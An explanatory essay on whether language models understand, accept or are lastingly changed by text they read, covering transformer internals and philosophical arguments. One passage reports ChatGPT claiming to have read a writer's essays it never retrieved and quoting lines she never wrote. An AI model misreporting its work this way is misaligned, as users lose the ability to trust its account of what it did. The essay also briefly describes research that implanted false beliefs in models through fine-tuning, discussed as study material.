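# Whether Language Models Understand, or Are Changed by, the Text They Process

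## What happens when a model receives text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People usually start by giving the chatbot some text, such as a question or a contract to summarise, and the model processes all of it along with any earlier conversation. Three further questions are whether the model understands the text, whether it takes the claims in it to be true, and whether processing the text changes the model. Philosophers were arguing about whether machines can understand text long before these models existed, and researchers now run experiments on all three questions.

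Suppose someone gives a model a page of baking advice stating that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake, use frozen butter, and add vinegar and boiling water to the batter. The person then asks for a cake recipe. The page is wrong. Cakes usually bake at around 350°F, and the model's training text will have contained that figure many times. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used these claims, among others, to test how deeply a model can come to believe something false.

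Checking the input shows whether the model received the page, but it is harder to show whether the model understood the page, accepted it, or changed because of it. If the model's recipe has 450°F in it, the page probably made a difference, but a crude program that copied the nearest number in front of "°F" would have produced the same line. If the recipe has 350°F in it, the page may have had no effect, or the model may have worked out exactly what the page claims and set it aside. The recipe alone can't separate these possibilities, so it helps to follow the page through the model.

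### Tokens, vectors and layers

A small separate program, the tokeniser, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the name "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den", while "beautiful" and "summer" stay whole. The model then looks up each token in a fixed table and replaces it with a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. At this point, the vector for "450" is the same whether the page is about pizza ovens or the price of a bicycle.

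Everything after that consists of adding to these vectors. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks many layers on top of one another. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one token position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{att}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{ff}}$$

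where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of the layer's two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel. It does no computing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite.

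### How the page reaches the recipe

Elhage and colleagues start with a model that has no layers. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is learn pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Giving this model the baking page would not change how it continues "Preheat the oven to", because nothing carries information from one token position to another. In a transformer, attention carries that information.

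An attention layer contains many heads, which work in parallel. From the vector $x_j$ of each token, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with matrices of weights: a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. To update position $i$, it compares the query at $i$ with the key of every token up to and including $i$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

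The first formula turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores from growing too large. The second formula uses the weights to average the value vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ converts that average into a vector to add to the residual stream.

In an example with invented numbers, the model has processed "Preheat the oven to". At the last of these tokens, one head gives a score of 3 to the marker that opens the text, 2 to "450" earlier in the text, 1 to "cake", and scores low enough to ignore to the rest. The resulting weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "450" makes up roughly a quarter of the mixture. A real head may have many thousands of tokens to weigh, and GPT-3, now an old model, repeated this process across 96 layers.

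By the upper layers, the vector at "450" represents more than a number, because attention heads in earlier layers have added information from "oven", "cake" and "professional". The same process lets a model connect a pronoun with its noun. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where "it" has to be linked to "class".

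A token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so if the page comes before the request for a recipe, the request cannot affect the vectors the model computes for the page. To save work, the software stores every token's keys and values at every layer in a key-value cache and runs each new token's queries against it. While the model writes the recipe, the page is present as a large table of temporary numbers in this cache.

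The feed-forward network works on each position separately and moves nothing between tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out a reading of it as a kind of memory:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w_u^{\text{in}})\, w_u^{\text{out}}$$

Each unit $u$ responds to a pattern in the incoming vector, $w_u^{\text{in}}$, and adds an associated vector, $w_u^{\text{out}}$, in proportion to the response ($g$ is a simple non-linear function). Training sets both vectors. Experiments by Meng and colleagues in 2022, which van Duijn and colleagues recount, traced many factual associations to feed-forward networks in the middle layers. So it is at least plausible that the old 350°F comes largely from these networks and the new 450°F from attention to the page, and that both are added to the same residual stream.

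After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the vector, one can (leaving aside a rescaling step) split each score into the contributions of individual heads and feed-forward networks. Suppose that without the page, "350" scores 3 points higher than "450". Probability grows exponentially with score, so "350" is about 20 times as likely. If the page adds 5 points to "450", then "450" leads by 2 points and is about 7 times as likely as "350". The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure, now processing its own output along with the original text.

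### Attending and grasping

The attention formula describes weighted mixing, though the word "attention" can suggest that a model has noticed a passage or taken it in. The heaviest weights often fall on tokens with almost no content. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, the first token often gets the most attention of any token in 98% of a model's heads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts its share at 20 to 50% of the total in some cases, even where that token is a meaningless opening marker. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that the weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to draw on still has to put its weight somewhere.

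The model still depends heavily on the sink. Xiao and colleagues, who named it, tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that this worked until the first few tokens dropped out, when the model's errors in predicting text rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four initial tokens fixed the problem. The reasons for this dependence seem to have little to do with the tokens' meaning, though another interpretation is that the model stores useful information at the sink and retrieves it later. Some newer designs remove the need for a sink. In one that the same paper describes, a gate on the attention output lets a head add nothing. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes another design, which gave heads a dedicated place to put spare attention weight, but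 the first token still drew substantial attention in several heads.

Attention weights on ordinary words are also an uncertain guide to what produced an answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different patterns of attention could yield equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of an input's importance. One reason is that the formula multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing. However, Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are mistaken, and they isolate a part of the attention pattern that does have a causal role in the output.

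Even if Naim and Asher are right, that would show only that "450" on the page played a causal role in producing "450" in the recipe, which is also true of the crude copying program. Ferrando and colleagues describe a more direct way to test this, which is to remove the token and measure how far the probability of the output falls. However, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that every removal requires another run of the model, which is part of why people look at attention weights instead.

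None of this shows that a model grasps nothing. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model only predicts tokens, and so can't reason, because developers trained it to predict the next token. A training objective doesn't fully describe the system that training produces. The same caution seems right for a model's components. Each attention head only averages vectors, but we can't infer from that alone what many layers of averaging and feed-forward computation accomplish together.

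### What changes and what stays put

Any text changes the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing the text. Even a page of random letters changes them, so a difference in activations alone shows little more than that the model received the text. Later outputs often change too, although a text may make a word such as "450" more likely without changing which word appears.

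Processing a prompt doesn't change a model's stored weights, though in a mathematical sense the prompt acts like a temporary change to them. The stored weights stay the same even when the model seems to learn something. Given "the sea – la mer" and "the window – la fenêtre", then "cheese", it will probably answer "fromage". Researchers call this in-context learning. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function without memory, which takes in a prompt, returns an answer and carries nothing over to the next call. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages, or a shortened version of them, with each new one.

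Changing the weights takes a separate step, usually further training of a finished model, which developers call fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues supplied the baking claim in a prompt in one case and, in another, by fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that presuppose it. They also tried altering selected weights directly, without further training. An ordinary conversation can change the weights only if a developer later uses the transcript as training material.

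Many systems that run on language models can also save facts to a file and put them back into the context on another day. van Duijn and colleagues compare such a file to a notebook, with the context as working memory and the weights as the long-term store. If a note saved on Monday includes "bake cakes at 450°F", a recipe written on Friday may well follow it. The combined system of model and notebook has changed since Monday, but the model itself has not, because the claim was only put back into its context.

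### Influence, uptake, acceptance and lasting change

*Influence* is any difference a text makes to the model's output, whether or not the text's meaning causes that difference. The baking page has influence even if it only makes the recipe chattier.

*Uptake* means that the meaning of the text becomes available to guide the model's inferences, reports and actions. A model shows a little uptake if it can report the recommended temperature. It shows more if it also infers that a cake baked at that temperature will brown sooner than usual, which the page doesn't state.

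*Acceptance* is treating the text's claims as true. It requires more than uptake, since one can report a claim, and even reason from it, without believing it. If the user asks for a recipe "following the page" and the model gives 450°F, it has followed an instruction and may or may not treat that temperature as correct. Writing code for a smart oven, one of the tasks that Slocum and colleagues set, is a better test of acceptance because the temperature is only a background assumption in that task.

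*Lasting change* is a difference in the model that remains after the text has left the context. Researchers can look for it in a new conversation that contains neither the text nor notes about it.

| Present | Absent | An everyday human example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Uptake | A shopper chooses a jar because its label is in elegant French, which she can't read. |
| Uptake | Influence on what the person does | A cook understands a recipe that calls for 450°F and bakes at 350°F as always. |
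| Uptake | Acceptance | A lawyer summarises the other side's case accurately and thinks it false. |
| Acceptance | Lasting change | A traveller trusts the departure board, walks to platform 6, and has forgotten the number by evening. |
| Lasting change | Acceptance | A man can still recite an advertisement from his childhood that he never believed. |

People and models differ most in the departure board example. The traveller might forget the platform within the hour or remember it for years, and nobody can predict which. With a model, we know in advance that nothing from the text of an ordinary conversation will remain in it afterwards unless someone saves the text or trains on it.

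## Philosophical arguments about whether processing text can be understanding it

A model that reports the baking page's temperature and infers that the cake will brown early has shown that it took in some of the page's content. Many philosophers would still deny that it understood anything. Most of the recent arguments concern the text a model writes. They need some adjusting before they apply to text it reads, such as the baking page, because a system could perhaps write meaningful sentences without understanding anything it receives.

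### The Chinese Room

The most famous argument is from Searle (1980), who argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that programs that could answer questions about stories did not understand them. Some researchers had concluded that they did. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote these programs in the 1970s to process short stories and answer questions about them, including questions the story didn't answer outright. For example, if a man in a story orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, a person would say that he didn't eat it, and so could a program of this kind.

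Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and to him the characters are "meaningless squiggles". A second batch arrives with rules, in English, for matching its characters to those in the first. Then comes a third batch, with more rules for choosing characters to send back out. He doesn't know that the people outside call the second batch a story and the third batch questions, or that they find his replies as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs:

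1. Running a program consists of manipulating symbols by their shape, according to rules.
2. The man in the room does exactly that with Chinese, and he understands no Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle also concluded that anything capable of producing intentionality, the property of being about something, must have causal powers equal to those of the brain. An artificial machine might have such powers, but it wouldn't get them from its program alone.

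The argument does not depend on where the rules came from, so if it works against Schank's programs, it also works against any current chatbot. A language model's rules are matrix multiplications that training has tuned, and a person with enough paper and a very long time could apply them to the baking page by hand.

The usual answer is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the stacks of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle responded that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

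Searle's response, in which the man memorises the rules, seems weaker than his original room argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his method, Searle takes a theory of how understanding arises and imagines doing what it prescribes. That works only if the person doing it would notice the understanding. The man who has memorised the rules could chat in English about the weather while producing Chinese answers about hamburgers, with neither conversation drawing on the other. It isn't obvious that we could tell from his English answers what else is going on in his head.

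Someone who agrees with Searle can still expect a model to draw inferences from the baking page and act on them. Uptake requires only that the page's meaning become available for those purposes. Searle would call the result a simulation of understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the view he named "weak AI" requires no more than that of a computer. So his argument affects what we call uptake, but it gives no reason to expect a model to fail a test of it.

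### Whether understanding needs experience

One could say that the man in the room lacks a certain kind of experience, since he sees the characters only as squiggles. Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), compares Jacques, who speaks only French, with Jack, who speaks only English, as they listen to the news in French. Both hear the same sounds, yet it seems natural to say that their experiences differ. If understanding a sentence always involves an experience like the one Jacques has, and language models have no experiences, then they understand nothing they process. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite a related point by Warner, that human reading calls up lived experience and combines it in new ways.

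Both premises are open to dispute. A driver deep in conversation may slow down at a roadworks sign and not remember it a minute later, yet it would be odd to say she hadn't understood it. Jacques also still understands French when he is asleep. On the other premise, there is no agreed test for whether a model has experiences. If understanding requires experience, then for now no experiment on a model's answers can settle whether it understands.

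### Symbol grounding and the octopus

Dictionaries define words with other words, so someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone would go from one string of characters to another without ever learning what they stand for. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He argued that at least some symbols need a connection to the world that doesn't depend on other symbols.

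*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a thought experiment to apply to language models the worry that processing text may not amount to understanding it. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is superb at statistics and eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how it worked for her friend, the octopus can draw only on how people have replied to similar-sounding messages. It also can't help when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks.

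Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate, which usually concern things outside language. They define understanding as getting from the expression to the intention. They argue that a system that learns only from expressions can't learn this relation, because it has access to only one side of it. By this argument, a model trained only on text couldn't receive the baking page and recover what its writer meant.

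Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This counts against Bender and Koller's prediction that a learner of this kind would fail in an emergency, although chatbots have learned from far more text than two islanders could exchange, including much about bears. It doesn't refute their conclusion about meaning, which they drew from their definition. The premise that models learn from text alone is also out of date. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* that developers now routinely add training on human judgements of a model's answers, and that some models also learn from images.

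### How much a line of text leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell, whose paper came out in August 2026, turn the octopus's all-or-nothing predicament into a matter of degree. They ask how often anyone could recover a speaker's intended meaning from the words alone. Call the meaning $M$, the utterance $U$ and the situation $C$. The situation covers everything apart from the utterance itself, from a pointing finger to the earlier conversation. Then

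$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty. It is zero when the meaning is certain and two bits when four meanings are equally likely. The left side is the uncertainty left for someone with only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty left for a listener who was also there, and the last term is the uncertainty that only the situation can remove.

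Their first theorem covers cases with a finite set of possible meanings, $\mathcal{M}$. If $p$ is the probability of recovering the right one from any representation of the utterance, then

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. Suppose a carpenter says "Pass me that one" with four tools on the bench, each as likely as the others. Someone with only a transcript faces two bits of uncertainty, and the formula gives a ceiling of 25%, the same as guessing. The apprentice who can see where the carpenter is pointing gets it right every time. No larger network or longer training can lift the transcript reader above 25%, because the missing information isn't in the transcript.

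The second theorem extends the result to continuous meanings such as colours, where a guess is correct if it is within distance $\epsilon$ of the target. The proof replaces the continuous space with a finite set of points at least $2\epsilon$ apart and bounds how often a decoder could pick the right point.

Cheng and Cotterell tested the theorems on real language, using about 905,000 short Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and about a fifth of the subtitles had a dropped pronoun. The task was to recover the pronoun from a model's activations. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was about 93%. Six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters all stayed below it, and barely improved on the 85% achieved by copying the pronoun when there is one and otherwise guessing "I". The second test used phrases, such as "Darkish red", with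 which people had described one of three colour chips to a partner. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the ceiling was 70%, and again no model reached it.

A human with only the subtitle would face the same limit, so the theorems don't distinguish people from models. They are also less discouraging for a whole page than for a single line, because the situation, as Cheng and Cotterell define it, includes the earlier conversation, which a model often has in its context. The surrounding sentences of the baking page leave little doubt about what "450°F" refers to. But the page can't show whether its author was sincere, and in this case researchers had made the claims up.

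The paper also cautions that success on its test would not show that a model uses the meaning of a text. The test measured whether a separate decoder, a small network trained for the purpose, could recover the meaning from the model's activations. Similarly, a botanist can work out from a tree's rings which years were dry, though the tree makes no use of that record. Uptake is impossible if the information isn't in the activations, but finding it there leaves open whether uptake occurs.

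### Intentions and tokens

Cheng and Cotterell take it for granted that the words came from a speaker who meant something. A chatbot's own words may not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions, and beliefs about what the words mean.
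2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So their outputs have no meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means the equipment. The philosophers expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If that is right, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though everyone around her found a different interpretation natural. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think she needed to consciously decide what the word meant, as long as a thought about the animal led her to speak.

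The second premise rests largely on how models process text. Tokens need not match units of meaning, and each token has one ID number and one starting vector, so "bat" enters the model the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. The same kind of network can also process protein sequences or brain scans, and according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing in a transformer's vectors could indicate to it whether they encode language or "the brain activity of a fish". Finally, training rewards only token prediction.

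A model could understand its input even if the first premise is true, because people wrote the baking page and its meaning doesn't depend on which machine later processes it. The second premise, if true, would count against understanding, because a system without even implicit beliefs about what words mean could hardly understand a page of them.

The argument against understanding based on tokenisation looks weak. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, a model breaks the word "How" into three letters, but tokenisers normally keep such a common word whole. They do split some words, but Stone and Stojnić reply that human listeners have a similar problem, because they must infer where words begin and end in an unbroken stream of speech, where "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it".

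The point about "bat" holds only for the vectors that first enter the model. Attention then adds information from the surrounding words, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models separate the senses of an ambiguous word in this way. Even the starting vectors carry some information about meaning, because they are learned in training, unlike the arbitrary numbers a tokeniser assigns to words. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used an algorithm to sort the fixed vectors for all 50,265 tokens of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, into 200 clusters. Many clusters held only symbols or fragments of words, but 67 clearly grouped words by meaning, including one for smells, one for family relations and one for gods.

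Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument, which doesn't depend on tokenisation. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, whose texts have exactly the same statistics as ours. A model that learned from those texts would end up with the same weights as one that learned from ours, so the weights can't depend on what the words mean.

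It is hard, though, to change what words mean without changing the statistics of the text. If "oven" meant umbrella, people would stop writing about preheating ovens. For the texts to match ours, the speakers of English\* would need to live in a world whose objects relate to one another just as ours do, including something they preheat before putting something else inside. The weights would then not determine which of two worlds with the same structure the words are about. This is a real limitation, but a much smaller one than having no information about meaning.

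### Meaning through causal history

Some philosophers think a language model's words can refer to things because of the words' history. In an example from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), recounted by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She finds an unreliable web page that credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, and she repeats the claim to her teacher. Her only belief about Peano is false, but her claim is still about him, because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. On this view, a speaker refers to something by belonging to a chain of use that leads back to it. Language models also get their words from such chains, because they receive text made up of what Mandelkern and Linzen call "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". The view therefore implies that the models' words refer too.

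On this view, the word "oven" on the baking page and whatever stands for it in the model would both trace back to the same kitchen appliances. The octopus would be in the same position, because it picked up the word "coconut" from someone who had seen a coconut.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a condition from Saul Kripke, the philosopher most associated with this theory of names. Whoever receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. A model without intentions can't meet this condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider a version by Cappelen and Dever that doesn't require intentions, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system has stored under it. On this version, a chatbot telling a customer named Muhammad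 about his credit score might be referring to Muhammad Ali, if the boxer is the main source of the information it has stored under "Muhammad".

Stone and Stojnić defend the view that chatbot language is meaningful. They start with three claims that can't all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, meaningful talk requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have none. They reject the second, for human speech as well as for chatbots. If a contestant in a trivia game means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake, she has said something false and loses the point. Her word meant rats even though she never intended to use it. Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's own child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests the patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

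They hold that a word gets its meaning from linguistic convention, and that an utterance contains the word if a chain of earlier uses connects the process that selected it to the word's origin. So the aardvark's name is a new word with an old spelling. They think rules of language even determine what pronouns refer to. For example, readers of "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" tend to feel that the speaker has wrongly called Reagan "her", although the sentence would make far more sense if "her" referred to Thatcher.

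Part of Stone and Stojnić's motive is to criticize what chatbots say. In 2025 ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays when it had not retrieved them, and it quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić want to be able to call these statements false, which they couldn't do if the statements were meaningless.

The slips show that a speaker's words can mean something other than what she intended. It is less clear that words keep their meaning when there are no intentions behind them at all, since the trivia contestant still intended to speak English. Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots to chess programs, whose outputs we count as chess moves even though the programs don't intentionally follow the rules. That seems right about chess, and those who think meaning requires intentions have to explain why language is different.

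Showing that a model's outputs are meaningful would do little to settle whether the model understands the text it receives. Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar" and say that it implies no mind. By their standard, even a crude program that retrieved passages and stitched them together would produce meaningful English. A chatbot's summary of the baking page could be meaningful and accurate even if the chatbot had not understood the page. If a model's outputs are not meaningful, researchers can still test the model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that people can learn from outputs by treating them as if a competent speaker had produced them, and a researcher can score a model's answers on the same basis.

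### Meaning as a place in a web

Other philosophers locate meaning in the relations among words or concepts. On this view, knowing what "and" means consists in being disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". If a word's meaning is its role in these relations, a model whose processing reproduces that role has grasped the meaning, even if it has never encountered what the word stands for. Piantadosi and Hill defended a position along these lines in 2022. In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) argues that using the word "justice" correctly takes only a mastery of its connections to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words, and that demanding more of a model is misguided.

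This view fits uptake best of those here because it makes understanding testable. A model has understood the claim about 450°F to the extent that it connects the claim to browning, burning and shorter baking times.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that structure alone is not enough for meaning. An AND gate, an electrical circuit that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high, has the same structure as the rules for "and", but nobody thinks the circuit means anything. The rules define the word only if the A and B in "A and B" already stand for statements, and whether a model's vectors do so is the question in dispute. The structure of a single word does seem too easy to match. An accidental match for a web of many thousands of words is harder to find, although the English\* case suggests that one could exist in principle.

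Durt argues in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that a model has only "co-text", his term for the text around a word. He is answering the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who used the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns part of the word's meaning when told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, and Manning concluded that models learn meanings in the same way. Durt replies that the explanation works for us because we already understand "Indian" and "oboe", and that we understand those words because we have lived among people and instruments. Even a baby finds other people's behaviour meaningful before it knows any words.

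Borchmann partly concedes this. He takes his framework from the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that other words can define most words, but that a few must get their meaning elsewhere, or the definitions would be circular. Both sides therefore accept that some words need anchors outside the web of definitions, but they disagree about how much a model loses without them. Durt thinks computing over co-text can make up for the missing surroundings remarkably well, because people wrote the text while living in those surroundings. Even if a model had none of these anchors, it might still work out everything the baking page implies about cakes.

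### Block's lookup table

If understanding shows itself in inferences, a natural way to test for it is to ask questions and check the answers. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the standing objection to any test of this kind. Block imagines programmers writing out every sensible conversation that could fit into a fixed time, say an hour, and storing them all in a machine. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and sends back the next one. It then repeats the procedure with everything typed so far. The machine would pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. The same method works for questions about documents. One stored entry would begin with the baking page, continue with "Will the cake brown early?" and end with "Yes."

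The machine Block described behaves just like someone who understands, but it understands nothing. He concluded that understanding can't be just a matter of behaviour, however good the behaviour is.

Nobody could build this machine. If a sensible speaker has only ten choices at each word, a conversation of a hundred words has $10^{100}$ versions, and the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Block replied that the machine need only be possible in principle, since his point was about what intelligence is, and he seems to be right about that. But the size of the table matters a great deal for using behaviour as evidence. If no physical system could pass a long, open-ended test by looking up the answers, then a system that does pass must be doing something else, and it is reasonable to ask what that is.

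A model may pass a short test with predictable questions without understanding the text, because its training data may have included many of the answers. Invented claims, such as the ones about frozen butter and vinegar, are useful because a model is unlikely to have memorised what follows from them.

### Three grades of understanding

Block's machine fails because of what is inside it, which suggests looking inside language models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) do this in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, drawing on Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". They argue that models have something analogous to this kind of understanding because they form internal structures that connect things. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three grades of it.

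Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. For example, researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge whether it was named, described, mentioned in another language or shown in a picture. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks those facts as they change. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and learned to represent which squares were occupied and by which player.

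Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. One example is a small model that learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, where $55 + 71 = 126$ wraps round to 13. The model first memorised the sums it had seen and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get the unseen sums right too. It now treated each number $a$ as an angle, $2\pi a/113$, and added two numbers by turning through one angle and then the other, which handles the wrapping automatically. A lookup table has no such rule for generating sums, and the model no longer needed the ones it had memorised.

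Beckmann and Queloz's argument would not persuade Searle, because the man in the room could also carry out the rotation method without knowing that he was adding. It will persuade people who already think that understanding depends on how a system organises its processing. For them, it also allows a more detailed answer than yes or no, since a model might have the concept of an oven and know many facts about ovens without having any principle for predicting what heat does to batter.

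The examples of the bridge and the loop of numbers show what training had built into a model's weights. Othello-GPT is the closest example to a model reading a new page, because it worked out the state of the board from moves it had just received. In this sense, a model would understand the baking page if it built a similar representation of the kitchen the page describes, whether or not it accepted that bakers work that way.

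Beckmann and Queloz also warn that models reach their answers very differently from humans, by running many partial methods at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at around 92 and another that works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Some critics see this reliance on partial methods as a reason to deny understanding, since we tend to think that the deepest understanding is simple. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that people look for a single neat rule partly because they can't hold a thousand rough ones in mind. Models can use that many at once, so Beckmann and Queloz don't think we should require every kind of understanding to be simple.

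These parallel mechanisms also make a model's answers harder to interpret. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies in which one mechanism in a model followed the logic of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements sounded overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that began by calling apples "vegetations" than an equally valid one that began by calling them edible fruits. Something similar could happen with the baking page. One mechanism might copy "450" from the page, another might work out what such heat would do to a cake, and a third might favour 350°F because it fits everything else the model has learned about cakes. A model that writes 350°F in the recipe may therefore still have understood the page perfectly well.

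## Understanding a text, accepting it and being changed by it

Most people would say that one can understand a page, disbelieve it and carry on as before. Spinoza held instead that a mind accepts every idea as it comprehends it, and can reject it only afterwards. A theory of meaning in modern linguistics also seems to tie understanding to acceptance and change, because it defines a sentence's meaning as the change the sentence makes in someone who accepts it. If either view rules out understanding without acceptance, then a model that gives 350°F after processing the baking page either failed to understand the page or accepted it briefly and then rejected it.

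### Meaning as a change of information

Philosophers have traditionally identified the meaning of a sentence with the conditions under which it is true. Dynamic semantics, which took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, treats a sentence as an instruction for updating information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) gives the example "Mary met a student yesterday. He needed help." On its own, the second sentence doesn't specify who needed help. Irene Heim, one of the founders of the approach, compared a listener to a clerk with a card file. The clerk opens a card for the student on hearing the first sentence, and adds a line to that card on hearing "he". Stokhof (2017) points out that in such theories the file gets its truth conditions only in a second step. So a clerk could presumably keep an excellent file on a novel without believing that the novel is true.

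Veltman, in *Defaults in Update Semantics* (1996), holds that someone knows what a sentence means if they know how it would change the information of anyone who accepts it. He represents a person's information as a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be as far as that person knows. Learning something removes worlds from the set.

Take two claims from the baking page: that bakers use frozen butter ($f$) and that they add vinegar ($v$). With a bar over a letter to mark a false claim, there are four possible worlds:

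$$W = \{fv,\; f\bar v,\; \bar f v,\; \bar f\bar v\}$$

Someone who knows nothing about baking can't rule out any of them. If $\sigma$ is the set of worlds a person has not ruled out, then accepting "Bakers use frozen butter" changes it to

$$\sigma[f] = \sigma \cap \{fv,\; f\bar v\}$$

The novice goes from four worlds to two and still knows nothing about vinegar.

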